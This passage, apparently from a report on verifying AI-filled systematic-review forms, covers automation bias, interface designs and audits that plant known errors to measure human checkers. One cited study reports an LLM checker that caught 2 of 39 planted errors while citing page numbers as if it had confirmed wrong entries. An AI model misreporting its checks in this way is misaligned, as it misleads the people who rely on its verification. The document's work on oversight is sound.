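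The share of notes that doctors leave unedited is just as ambiguous. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and physicians rated 356 of the drafts. According to a 2026 commentary in Medical Economics, 94.7% of the rated drafts were free of serious errors, and doctors signed nearly 15% of notes with no edits. Those notes may not have needed any. The error rate may also be too low, since it excludes errors the raters missed.

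*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* also measured checking indirectly, by surveying clinicians, who said they verified 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more reported checking less, and those who had seen errors reported checking more. Complacency would produce this pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that experienced users may skip the parts they have good reason to consider safe.

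A second AI could check the draft, but it may be poor at noticing missing facts. Fox and colleagues gave AI checkers pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. Across eight designs, the checkers scored between 79% and 94% at picking out the worse note when the error was an added or altered statement, but between 50% and 63% when a fact was missing (chance is 50%). They did better if they first listed the facts in the conversation, then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of complete ones, so it still missed most omissions. Composo, the company behind the study, uses AI checkers in its own work.

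### From the clinic to the review team

Doctors' catch rates don't transfer to reviewers checking extraction forms. Whether a doctor notices ketoacidosis depends on medical knowledge and on how the patient describes the symptoms, neither of which affects whether a reviewer finds 240 in a flow diagram. A reviewer also has the advantage of being able to reread the paper, while a doctor checking a visit note may have only memory to rely on, unless someone has kept a recording or transcript.

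Doctors can edit a draft without finding its errors, and the same should be true of reviewers checking AI-filled extraction forms, because the problem doesn't depend on medicine. A reviewer can rewrite a clumsy description of the treatment and leave the wrong dose in it. In Biro's study, for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the reply but left the error in.

A shared draft should also influence people who check extraction forms. The effect may be strongest in fields that call for a written summary, such as a description of the treatment or the reasons for a risk-of-bias rating. Many different answers are acceptable in these fields, as in a reply to a patient, so a checker can keep the software's choice of what to mention without accepting a false statement. In a review of exercise programmes, for example, the software might describe every programme by its length and never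 mention whether it was supervised. If supervision turned out to explain why some programmes worked, the team would have to go back to the papers.

The junior doctors in Small's study worked most like reviewers because they hadn't treated the patients and relied on a written record. They read it quickly before seeing the drafts and still left errors in them, but they had only 3 minutes for each version and would have struggled to check every statement against the record. A reviewer's main advantage over a doctor is being able to look things up, and a reviewer who reads a paper and then checks the form from memory loses that advantage.

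## Interfaces meant to keep the check genuine

Software can make it easier for a reviewer to reopen the paper, or harder to skip that step. The simplest approach is to halt the work until someone clicks to confirm it. CoSLR, a review system from Tampere University in Finland, does this. LLMs draft the research questions, search strings and report, and the researcher has to approve the search, choose the papers and validate the report.

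In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, try CoSLR for about 15 minutes, then asked how much they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. On a five-point scale, 22 people (34.9%) chose 4 or 5, 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Those who trusted the output more also expected CoSLR to save them more time.

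Islam and colleagues take a rating of 4 or 5 to mean that someone would let unchecked text stand. The question doesn't establish that, since a person can trust a summary and still check it, and the study didn't observe anyone checking. But they are right that a confirmation step is weak, because a person can click through it without reading anything. They suggest making people open a cited source or confirm particular claims against it at the stages where a mistake would do the most damage, but they have not yet tested this.

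### Links from an entry to its source

Source links let the checker click on an entry to open the paper at the passage it came from. This reduces the effort of looking, and that effort is one of the main reasons people accept entries unread. Similarly, at the full-text stage, the browser extension by Kataoka and colleagues shows the LLM's verdict on a PDF along with the pages that support it.

A link helps the checker quickly spot an entry that misstates its passage, but it can make it harder to notice that the software chose the wrong passage. In the invented trial that randomised 240 people and analysed 212, the link opens the results table, which shows 212, so the checker has less reason to open the flow diagram. Some of the RobotReviewer volunteers similarly worried that highlights would replace reading the article.

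Suppose a draft contains 100 wrong entries. In 50 of them the software misread the right passage, and in the other 50 it copied a real value from the wrong passage. A checker who searches the paper unaided catches 60% of each kind and leaves 40 errors. A checker who follows the software's links to its source passages catches 90% of the first kind but only 20% of the second, and leaves 45. The second checker may work twice as fast, but 40 of the 45 remaining errors are real values from the wrong passage, which later readers are least likely to notice.

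These rates are invented, but *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) offers some evidence that supporting material can draw attention away from the source. Eye tracking showed that when AI advice came with an explanation, users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on.

The Data Abstraction Assistant trial tested source links with systematic reviewers and found no gain in accuracy over ordinary verification. The reviewers made the links themselves, which probably explains some of the extra time they took. An LLM would save reviewers this work, but making a link at least requires them to find the passage. One possible improvement is to link each entry to every place where the paper reports a similar quantity, so that the 240 appears beside the 212.

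### Deciding before the machine's answer appears

To keep people from anchoring on its answer, software can withhold it until they have given their own, make them wait for it, or show it only on request. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared cognitive forcing with simply explaining the AI's recommendations. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance, which here means agreeing with the AI when it is wrong.

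The designs that improved participants' decisions weren't the ones they liked or trusted most. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes the same trade-off in other work, and adds that some forcing designs take more time. Among the original participants, those with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, benefited disproportionately. Forcing steps may therefore be least helpful to checkers who are less inclined to think hard, the group that most needs them.

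Other experiments favour letting the person go first. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which human–AI teams did worse when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. Notes from participants in the 2022 work suggest they had the same experience, though nobody measured it.

Hiding the AI's answer until the checker has given their own adds more work in extraction than in screening. A screener has to decide on every abstract anyway, so the only added time is spent settling disagreements. In extraction, answering first on every field means extracting the whole paper. Verification took about half as long as extraction by hand in *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, so answering first would roughly double the checker's work.

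*DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for assessing documents against set criteria, has reviewers complete their own evaluation before they see the AI's. It then shows the two side by side, with the differences highlighted and supporting excerpts attached. Its designers say the excerpts let reviewers verify the AI's claims without redoing the whole evaluation. That is true, but reviewers still have to do one full evaluation themselves.

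An extra step that slows down only objections will encourage people to accept entries. Crowd workers rejected fewer emissions figures when they had to type a correction for each objection. Accepting an entry should therefore take some effort too, such as selecting the sentence that supports it.

Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still be influenced by it, and may switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. If the software saves both their first and final answers, the team can at least count how often this happens.

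### Leaving some fields blank

A quicker compromise for extraction is to pre-fill most of the form and hide the software's answers to the rest. The checker extracts the hidden fields from the paper, and the software then shows both answers. If every field takes equally long, leaving a fifth of them blank would raise the checking time from 8.0 minutes per trial to about 9.7, not counting the time spent on disagreements.

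Settling the disagreements could take longer than the extraction. Suppose the software is wrong on 50 of every 1,000 hidden fields, and a person working alone is wrong on 20%, roughly the rate in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial. If their errors are independent, the person gets about 190 fields wrong where the software is right. The team then has up to 240 disagreements to settle, and the software is right in about four out of five. Someone who notices this may start siding with the software by default, which would reintroduce automation bias at the last step.

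Even so, people have much more reason to reopen the paper when the software is wrong in one of every five disagreements than when it is wrong in one of every 20 entries. They can also find their own mistakes through the comparison.

A team can hide the software's answer for the primary outcome to protect the most important number from anchoring, or hide randomly chosen fields to measure how often people agree with the software when they can't see its answer. The team can then compare that rate with the acceptance rate on visible fields, a comparison the RobotReviewer user study lacked.

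The list of outcomes may be the most useful part of the form to leave blank. If the checker writes that list from the paper's methods section before seeing the draft's rows, an omission such as a missing one-year result shows up as a difference between the list and the draft. Most of the other designs only help people check entries that are already in the draft.

It is an open question whether leaving a few fields blank also makes people check the pre-filled ones more carefully. Reading the paper to fill in the blanks should help, but people might also treat the blanks as the real work and the rest as already done.

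### Marking uncertain entries

Software can mark the entries it scores as least certain, so that the checker spends time where errors are most likely. If 50 of 1,000 entries are wrong and the software marks 100 entries, including 40 of the wrong ones, checking the marked entries at 2 minutes each takes 200 minutes. That is 5 minutes for each error among them, compared with 40 minutes per error in a full check. If the marks are unrelated to accuracy, they cover about 5 errors, the same as a random sample of 100 entries.

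Good marks also make the remaining errors harder to find. In the first case, the 900 unmarked entries contain only 10 errors, or one in 90, and a checker can easily take the lack of a mark as a sign that an entry is correct. The students in the prescribing experiment were in a similar position when the software raised no alert about an unsafe medicine.

So the design depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. One way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran 12 LLMs five times each on 518 papers from two reviews. Some of the models' answers varied even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes output least random.

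Consistency between runs was a poor guide to a model's accuracy. On the 126 papers from one review, GPT-4o was the most accurate model, averaging 83.0%, but its score was the second most variable between runs. Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model each scored 61.1% in all five runs, possibly because both gave nearly every paper the same verdict.

Those figures compare different models. Within a single model, answers that change from run to run could still be less reliable than those that stay the same. A team can find out by checking random samples of marked and unmarked entries against the papers. If the error rates are similar, the marks don't help reviewers find errors.

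### Showing the reasons

Experiments disagree about whether checkers are better at spotting bad reasoning when the software explains why it chose an answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for the mixed results. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task or an explanation against the ease of accepting the answer. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance varied with the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and with the money at stake. Explanations reduced it in some conditions.

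In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos says people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. By contrast, she says, checking the AI's summary and explanation in an earlier reading-comprehension experiment was as hard as doing the reading, and people accepted the AI's decision, as the cost–benefit account predicts.

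Some entries on an extraction form suit this kind of explanation. Suppose the software has calculated a standard deviation of 5.1 for a group of 100 people whose mean has a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 6. If the form also shows "√100 × (6 − 4) ÷ 3.92", a checker can compare the three inputs with the paper and do the arithmetic in under a minute, instead of having to work out where 5.1 came from. But a paragraph on why a trial is at low risk of bias takes seconds to read and much longer to test, because the checker has to look for whatever it leaves out.

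Explanations of that second kind can make people defer to the AI more. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Those with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject a proposal. The rationales increased compliance further, but the decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone.

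Accounts of this experiment differ on whether explained advice was better than no advice. An earlier working paper by Lane and Boussioux (2025) has a more optimistic title, *The Narrative AI Advantage*. The 2025 conference abstract and *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, a summary from the Foster School of Business at one of the universities involved, both report that the two AI groups outperformed people working alone. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which bare recommendations improved decision quality and explained ones did not. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable, because every version that reports it finds that explanations increased compliance without improving decisions.

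Wright also reports that the rationales led to more wrong rejections and fewer "productive overrides", where a person correctly overrules the AI. A rejection counted as wrong if an independent expert panel would have advanced the proposal, though a panel can also misjudge an unusual idea. Still, the result is worrying for abstract screening, because a fluent reason to exclude a study could lead to more wrong exclusions, the one kind of screening error that nobody is likely to catch later.

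Other recent work points to similar problems:

- In the nurse-scheduling study, several users said explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of it users accepted.
- *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers and varied whether they saw no AI reasoning, a little or a lot. The title states the finding. A reviewer might likewise set aside something the software doesn't know, for instance that two papers report the same trial.
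- Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of skin-lesion diagnosis by primary care doctors and laypeople, in which explanations may have done more harm than good in some situations.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) note in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that people generally find AI narratives understandable and trustworthy. These opinions don't show that the narratives help people check answers, since a narrative can support a wrong answer.

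A more promising variant gives reasons on both sides. *Contrastive Explanations* cites a fact-checking experiment in which people relied less on an LLM's wrong predictions when it presented evidence for and against a claim. For a sample size, the software could show "212 analysed" and "240 randomised" and let the checker choose. This takes slightly longer than confirming one number, but the checker has to read the field's definition to choose.

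### Warning people that the machine makes mistakes

A warning takes seconds to read and is easy to add to any tool. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments in which people judged whether invented tissue samples contained more dark or light cells. The groups with AI support classified 60 samples with the AI's advice and then 25 without it. The AI's mistakes all went in one direction, so the last 25 samples showed whether people had picked up its bias.

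In the first experiment, with 175 participants, one group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third got no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but stressing the errors did more to stop people following wrong advice and picking up the AI's bias. Vicente and Matute also cite studies by Kim and Song in which either figure made people less likely to accept advice and the wording made no difference. The effect of the wording is therefore less certain than the effect of mentioning accuracy at all.

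In the second experiment, with 198 participants, a general warning about AI errors and biases reduced the bias that people carried into the unaided stage. The third experiment, with 243 participants, added a group that received the warning but no AI advice. The warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than those who worked alone. Whether the AI's mistakes were false positives or false negatives made no significant difference.

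These results don't show that reviewers would do better without AI. People could classify these samples well unaided, and the AI's mistakes were easy to see, whereas extraction software may be as accurate as the person checking it. The experiments were also short, and a reviewer who sees the same banner every day for months will probably stop reading it. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no detectable effect in Skitka's simulated cockpit. A warning is worth having because it takes almost no effort to add, but it is a weak reason to skip any other safeguard. "About 3 entries in every 100 are wrong" is a better warning than "97% accurate".

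### Reading only the cases on which two models disagree

If two models process every record and people see only the disagreements, they have less to read, and errors are no longer rare in what they do read. This saves effort and avoids boredom. But if both models make the same error, people never see it.

A low rate of disagreement between two models can be a bad sign, because they may be making the same errors. Suppose each model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. If their errors are independent, they share about 10 and disagree on about 180 decisions. If they share 60, they disagree on only 80. The second pair looks more reliable and leaves less than half as many disagreements to read, but a checker who resolved every one correctly would still leave 60 errors, compared with about 10 for the first pair.

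For the review of software for teaching comments, *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, for example, one of the researchers judged a sample of papers at the full-text stage that two LLMs had also judged. The models agreed on 51 of the 53 papers with a clear human verdict. Settling the 2 disagreements would have corrected one mistake by each model. But both models had excluded 4 of the 38 papers that belonged in the review, and a person who read only the disagreements would not have seen them.

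The team recovered those four because its sample included papers on which the models agreed. The team took 429 papers forward, 424 because both models had included them. In the sample, both models had included 33 of the 38 eligible papers. If that rate held throughout, about 60 eligible papers are still missing. This estimate is uncertain because the sample began as a convenience pilot and only one person decided which of its papers were eligible.

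People may also struggle with the cases they do receive. At the abstract stage, two people each gave a clear verdict on the same 51 records but agreed on only 36. Cohen's kappa was 0.11, barely better than chance. The eligibility criteria may often be vague for cases on which two models disagree, and a clearer criterion would then help more than another opinion.

For extraction, the same team used a third model to settle 1,545 disputed labels. The team also required each positive answer to include a sentence copied word for word from the paper, and this requirement overturned 347 answers. Such a rule catches some invented data without any human effort, but a real sentence from the wrong part of the paper would pass.

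The choice of models also matters. In the larger of the two reviews studied by Hida and colleagues, the models' accuracy ranged from 37% to 84%, and the best model ranked only fourth in the smaller review. A team can't assume that a pair that worked on its last review will work on the next. Reading a random sample of the agreed cases uses some of the time saved, but it is the only part of this design that can reveal shared errors.

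### The designs compared

| Design | Errors it addresses | Evidence | Tested with systematic reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation click | None, unless the person chooses to check | About a third of CoSLR's users reported high trust in unchecked output | Partly: the users included researchers, but review experience wasn't required |
| Source links | Misread passages, but not values from the wrong passage | No gain in accuracy in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial | Yes, with drafts and links made by people |
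| Deciding first and other forcing steps | Wrong suggestions that people would anchor on | Less overreliance than with simple explanations (Buçinca and colleagues) | No |
| Some fields left blank | Wrong values in those fields, and missing outcomes if the list itself is blank | Indirect, from studies of deciding first | No |
| Uncertain entries marked | Wrong entries about which the software is unsure | Consistency between runs was a poor guide to which model was accurate (Hida and colleagues) | No |
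| Reasons shown | Wrong entries with reasons that are quick to check | Helped in some maze tasks (Vasconcelos and colleagues), but raised compliance without better decisions on innovation proposals (Lane and colleagues) | No |
| Warnings | Wrong suggestions that people would follow without thinking | Partial protection in three experiments (Vicente and Matute) | No |
| Only disagreements between models | Errors that one model makes and the other doesn't | Both models excluded 4 of 38 eligible papers in one sample | Used in one review, without a comparison group |

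## Measuring the check with planted errors

Most of the interface designs in the previous section are untested with systematic reviewers, so a team that adopts one has to test whether it helps its own checkers catch more errors. It can do this by planting known errors in the draft and counting how many the checkers find. Teams usually already have data on how many entries people changed and how long they took, but neither measure can replace the share of planted errors found.

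*ReviewPilot* (2026), which describes a set of AI agents for screening and extraction, reports that checks against the sources corrected three values. The corrections were worthwhile, since some restored the number of participants. But without knowing how many errors there were, we can't tell whether the checks caught 3 out of 3 or 3 out of 30.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI builds and tests, recommends comparing how often people override the machine with how often it is wrong. As with the RobotReviewer volunteers, this comparison gives only an upper limit on the catch rate, because people may have changed entries that were correct. Checking time is no better a guide, since someone can spend two minutes reading the wrong table.

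Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, show that a checker can propose many edits and still miss most errors. They had an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, review one person's extraction from ten documents. It proposed 53 changes, of which the researchers thought 12 might add something. They then planted 39 errors in the data, including wrong publication dates and swapped columns, and told the model to compare the entries carefully with the documents. It found 2 of the 39 errors and passed nine of the ten wrong dates as correct. For some other wrong entries, it cited page numbers as if it had confirmed them.

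No published audit with planted errors seems to exist for people who check extraction forms or screening decisions in a systematic review, though a review's appendix could contain one. The six studies that Mathes and colleagues found dealt with how often extraction errors occur, which extraction method people use and who does the extracting. The experiments with crowd workers and doctors did use planted errors, but in emissions tables and replies to patients. *Human review*, by the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists a similar method, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as one way to make sure that people who review AI decisions are contributing something.

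### Running the audit

An audit for a review team could go as follows:

1. List the kinds of error that the software makes on this sort of paper.
2. Take records whose correct answers someone has already verified, and plant one or two errors in each.
3. Write down every planted error with its correct value, and give this key to someone who won't do any checking.
4. Mix the altered records with ordinary drafts and have people check them all in the usual way, with the usual software and deadlines.
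5. Open the key and score each type of error separately.
6. Put the verified version of every altered record back before anyone analyses the data.

Five types would cover much of what can go wrong.

| Error | How to plant it |
|---|---|
| Swapped arms | Exchange the results of the treatment and placebo groups |
| Wrong time point | Enter the 12-week result where the review needs the 8-week one |
| Standard error entered as standard deviation | Copy the standard error from the paper into the field for the standard deviation |
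| Missing outcome | Delete the whole row, leaving no blank that hints at it |
| Wrongly excluded study | Change the software's recommendation on an eligible abstract to "exclude" |

The best source of realistic errors is the team's own software. The team can run it on papers from an earlier review and record its mistakes. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) gives an example from a lung cancer trial that reported results for several subgroups. When Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted them in a single pass, 8 of the 12 rows contained at least one error and 2 were missing.

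Published corrections are another source of errors to plant. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* lists mistakes that appeared in trial reports, such as standard errors labelled as standard deviations and a study length of 158 weeks instead of 216. It also reports that 24 of 127 articles included in 40 systematic reviews had an erratum. This matters for step 2, because if the key comes from an uncorrected article, a checker who finds the right value gets marked wrong.

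A planted error also has to look like the rest of the draft. If the software links each entry to its source, the wrong 12-week result should link to the 12-week column. If the software gives reasons for its exclusions, the wrong exclusion needs a plausible one. Otherwise checkers will spot the error from its odd formatting without reading the paper.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planting errors when natural ones are too rare to measure detection. They also insist on scoring false alarms, because otherwise a checker who rejects every entry gets a perfect score. In an extraction audit, the false alarms are false corrections. Each one needs to be checked against the source paper before it is counted, because the checker may have found a real error that the earlier verification missed.

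Scoring detection by type of error shows the team what to fix. *Development and validation of a checklist* reports on people who reviewed automatically generated radiotherapy plans. Physicists detected 25% of errors in scaling the dose without a checklist and 75% with one. Errors in the position of a reference point were among the easiest to find with or without the checklist. A single overall rate would not have shown that reviewers most needed help with dose errors.

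### From a catch rate to the errors that remain

Suppose the checkers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, a catch rate of 75%. With only 60 errors, chance affects that rate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from 63% to 84%.

In the ordinary drafts, the same people found 30 natural errors, which nobody had planted. If they caught natural errors at the same rate, then

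errors that existed = errors found ÷ catch rate = 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

and 10 remain in the forms. At the two ends of the interval, the estimate is about 6 or about 18. The real uncertainty is somewhat wider, because chance also affects how many natural errors the checkers happened to find. Even if the true catch rate were exactly 75%, finding 30 errors would be compatible with anything from about 4 to 18 left over.

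The number of planted errors needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a rate of about 75% to within 10 percentage points, a team needs

1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 72

planted errors. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many, or about 288. Both figures assume that each planted error is a separate test. If one careless person checks a third of the forms, many of the misses come from the same cause, and the margin should be wider.

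The estimate of 10 remaining errors also assumes that the natural errors have the same mix of types as the planted ones. Here is an invented breakdown of the same audit, with 12 planted errors of each type.

| Type | Planted errors caught, of 12 | Natural errors found | Natural errors estimated | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped arms | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong time point | 9 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
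| Standard error as standard deviation | 11 | 4 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Missing outcome | 6 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Wrongly excluded study | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 of 60 | 30 | 44.4 | 14.4 |

The totals for planted and found errors haven't changed, but the estimate of remaining errors has risen from 10 to about 14. Most of these are missing outcomes, so the team now knows what to recheck. The estimate of 9 missing outcomes is rough, though. Checkers caught 6 of the 12 planted omissions, which gives an interval of 25% to 75% for the catch rate, so between 3 and about 26 outcomes could still be missing.

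The method also fails when checkers find no natural errors of a given type. If they found no natural missing outcomes, dividing zero by the catch rate gives an estimate of zero, even if they caught only one in twelve of the planted ones. A team should be more worried about a type of error when checkers found no natural examples and the catch rate was low.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking the catch rate over time, which could show whether checkers are becoming complacent. Small audits are poor at detecting such a change. If two audits of 60 planted errors each give catch rates of 75% and then 60%, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points either way, so the fall could be due to chance. A team would do better to plant a few errors every month and compare yearly catch rates.

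To test whether automation bias causes a low catch rate, a team could plant the same errors in drafts that checkers believe a person wrote and in drafts they believe software wrote.

### Two checkers and no planted errors

A team that doesn't want to plant anything can have two people check the same draft without seeing each other's corrections. If the first finds *n*₁ real errors, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated number of errors in the draft is

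*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

The reasoning is similar to that for planted errors, with the errors the first checker finds taking the place of the planted ones. Suppose the first checker finds 30 errors and the second finds 28, with 21 on both lists. The second checker caught 21 of the first checker's 30, or 70%. If the second checker caught 70% of all the errors, there were 40 in total, since 28 is 70% of 40. Together the two checkers found 37 different errors, so about 3 remain.

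Someone still has to confirm that each listed "error" is real, because a false correction on one person's list inflates *N*. The estimate is also unstable when the lists share few errors. With only 2 shared errors, one more match would cut *N* by a third.

The bigger problem is the assumption, stated in GeeksforGeeks' *Mills’ Error Seeding Model*, that all errors have an equal chance of being detected. In real drafts some errors are much harder to see than others, usually for everyone. Suppose a draft has 40 obvious errors, which each checker catches 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each catches 20% of the time. On average, each of two checkers finds 40 errors, about 33 of which the other also finds, so the estimated total, *N*, is about 48. Together they have found about 47 different errors, so the team concludes that one or two are left, when there are actually about 13.

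Errors that neither person can see, such as those involving a result that appears only in a supplement nobody opens, don't affect *N*, so the estimate covers only the visible errors.

Checkers who start from the same AI draft are especially likely to miss the same errors, and their similar lists of corrections can then wrongly suggest that few errors remain. So *N* is best read as a minimum, provided the two people worked in the same way. If one concentrated on the tables and the other on the text, they would find different errors, *m* would be small, and *N* could be too high.

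Planted errors avoid part of this difficulty because the team knows about them even when nobody finds them. But they measure detection only for the types of error the team thought to plant.

### Error seeding in software

Programmers have used this method for decades. Harlan Mills proposed adding known faults to a program and estimating how many real faults remained from the share of known ones that testers found. A worked problem in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* uses the same arithmetic as the review audit. Testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 real ones, which implies that the program began with 300 real faults and still has 81.

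Planted errors measure a check well only to the extent that they resemble real ones. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) tested this resemblance in software. The study used one program with 38 real faults and seven others in which people had planted faults by hand, making them as realistic as they could. The researchers also generated faults automatically in all eight programs with simple rules, such as changing a constant or deleting a statement. They then ran thousands of sets of test cases to see which faults each set detected. The generated faults were about as easy to detect as the real ones, while those planted by hand seemed to be harder.

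All of the real faults came from a single program, and the study used automated tests rather than human readers to look for faults. Still, the result suggests that people who invent errors may make them too hard to catch. If planted errors are harder to catch than natural ones, the measured catch rate will be too low and the team will overestimate how many errors remain. Planting errors by a rule, such as "swap the arms in every tenth form", is probably safer.

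Planted errors can also be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on psychology papers with 100 planted errors, ten in each paper. The errors in the first set were so basic that the models found them immediately. Making good errors required deleting text, so that a reviewer had to notice that something important was missing. This is easier for review teams, because deleting a row from a form takes a moment and produces one of the errors that checkers find hardest to catch.

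### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have the most experience of planting errors in people's daily work. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the software immediately shows whether it had inserted that threat. Airports do this partly to measure screeners' performance and partly to keep them alert, because real bombs are so rare.

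In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data as a measure* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a false threat to about 3% of bags. The researchers could compare these results with those of the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

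Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the false threats had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which is good evidence that planted errors measure a real ability. But screeners detected only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than on the false threats. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against expecting someone who finds 90% of the false threats to find 90% of real ones. In an earlier study they cite, screeners thought about a third of the images at one airport looked unrealistic, and an image that looks pasted in is easier to spot.

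If a review audit overstated its checkers' catch rate in the same way, more errors would remain than calculated. With a true catch rate of 65% instead of 75%, the 30 natural errors found would imply about 46 in total, with 16 left.

The airport's scores also became less informative over time. Screeners' average detection rate rose above 90%, which left little room for differences between them. They may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing more of the images that nearly everyone detects, which makes sense for telling good screeners from bad ones. But an audit meant to estimate how many natural errors remain needs planted errors that are as hard to spot as the natural ones, so it should keep the easy ones if the software's mistakes are easy to spot.

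Screeners' attention can also fade within a session. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a study of false-threat data in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A review audit should therefore spread its planted errors across the day's work instead of putting them all in the first few forms.

### When checkers expect to be tested

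Planting errors makes errors more common, which may make people better at finding them. In a good draft with 20 natural errors in 1,000 entries, adding 60 planted ones raises the error rate from 2% to about 8%. Checkers soon learn that they find errors when they look, so they check more carefully during the audit than they normally would. To keep planted errors down to one entry in 100, a team would have to spread 60 of them over 6,000 entries, or about 50 forms as long as those in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial. Few single reviews are that large, but an organisation that produces many reviews could pool its audits if the same people use the same software in all of them.

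Knowing about the audit may have a similar effect. An early argument for seeding faults in software was that programmers would search harder if they knew someone else had planted errors in the program. Carroll and colleagues' comparison of hip replacement reviews, *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, suggests that extractors might make fewer errors if they knew someone would double-check a sample.

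Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose using planted flaws to test the people who review AI agents' work inside AI companies. They cite airports and clinical laboratories as precedents. US regulators require clinical laboratories to process samples whose results are known but undisclosed. They think such tests plausibly overstate how well people detect real problems, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

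A review team could measure how much announcing the audit affects checking by announcing it for one batch of forms and not for another. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, makes a similar comparison between a neutral condition and one in which the audit is explicit. If people catch 80% of planted errors in the announced batch and 60% in the other, 60% is the better guide to ordinary work. Each batch would need enough errors of its own, so the team would have to plant twice as many.

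### Keeping planted errors out of the review

The worst outcome of an audit is a planted error left in the published review. *What Is Software Bug Seeding?*, a blog post by the testing company QATestLab, describes forgetting to remove seeded errors as the main problem with the method in software. A leftover error is less likely to be caught in a review than in software, where it may cause a crash or fail a later test.

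Checkers may replace a planted error with another wrong value, so removing only the errors they missed isn't enough. In the example, that would fix the 15 they missed but leave any wrong corrections among the 45 they caught. It is safer to do the audit on copies, delete them all afterwards, and restore the verified records from storage. Someone can then compare the final dataset with the key to confirm that all 60 entries are correct.

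When screening software learns from people's decisions, accepting a planted exclusion may cause it to push similar studies down the list. Restoring that record won't undo the change in order, so the screening audit should run in a separate copy of the project.

### Consent and trust

A secret audit would avoid alerting the checkers, but if they discover that someone has been feeding them false data, they may reasonably resent it. They may also start to treat every strange entry as a test and stop reporting real faults in the software. The airport's screeners knew they were being tested with false threats. A review team can similarly ask everyone to agree in advance to planted errors at some point in the year, without giving the dates. This makes the test less realistic, but people's vigilance probably fades if the audit is months away.

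Immediate feedback is less suitable for a review than for airport screening. Buser and colleagues mention that a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no planted threat may wrongly assume that it contains no real one. Likewise, a checker who learns that a suspicious number wasn't planted might assume it is correct. It is better to show checkers their results after they finish the batch, with the passages that would have revealed each error they missed.

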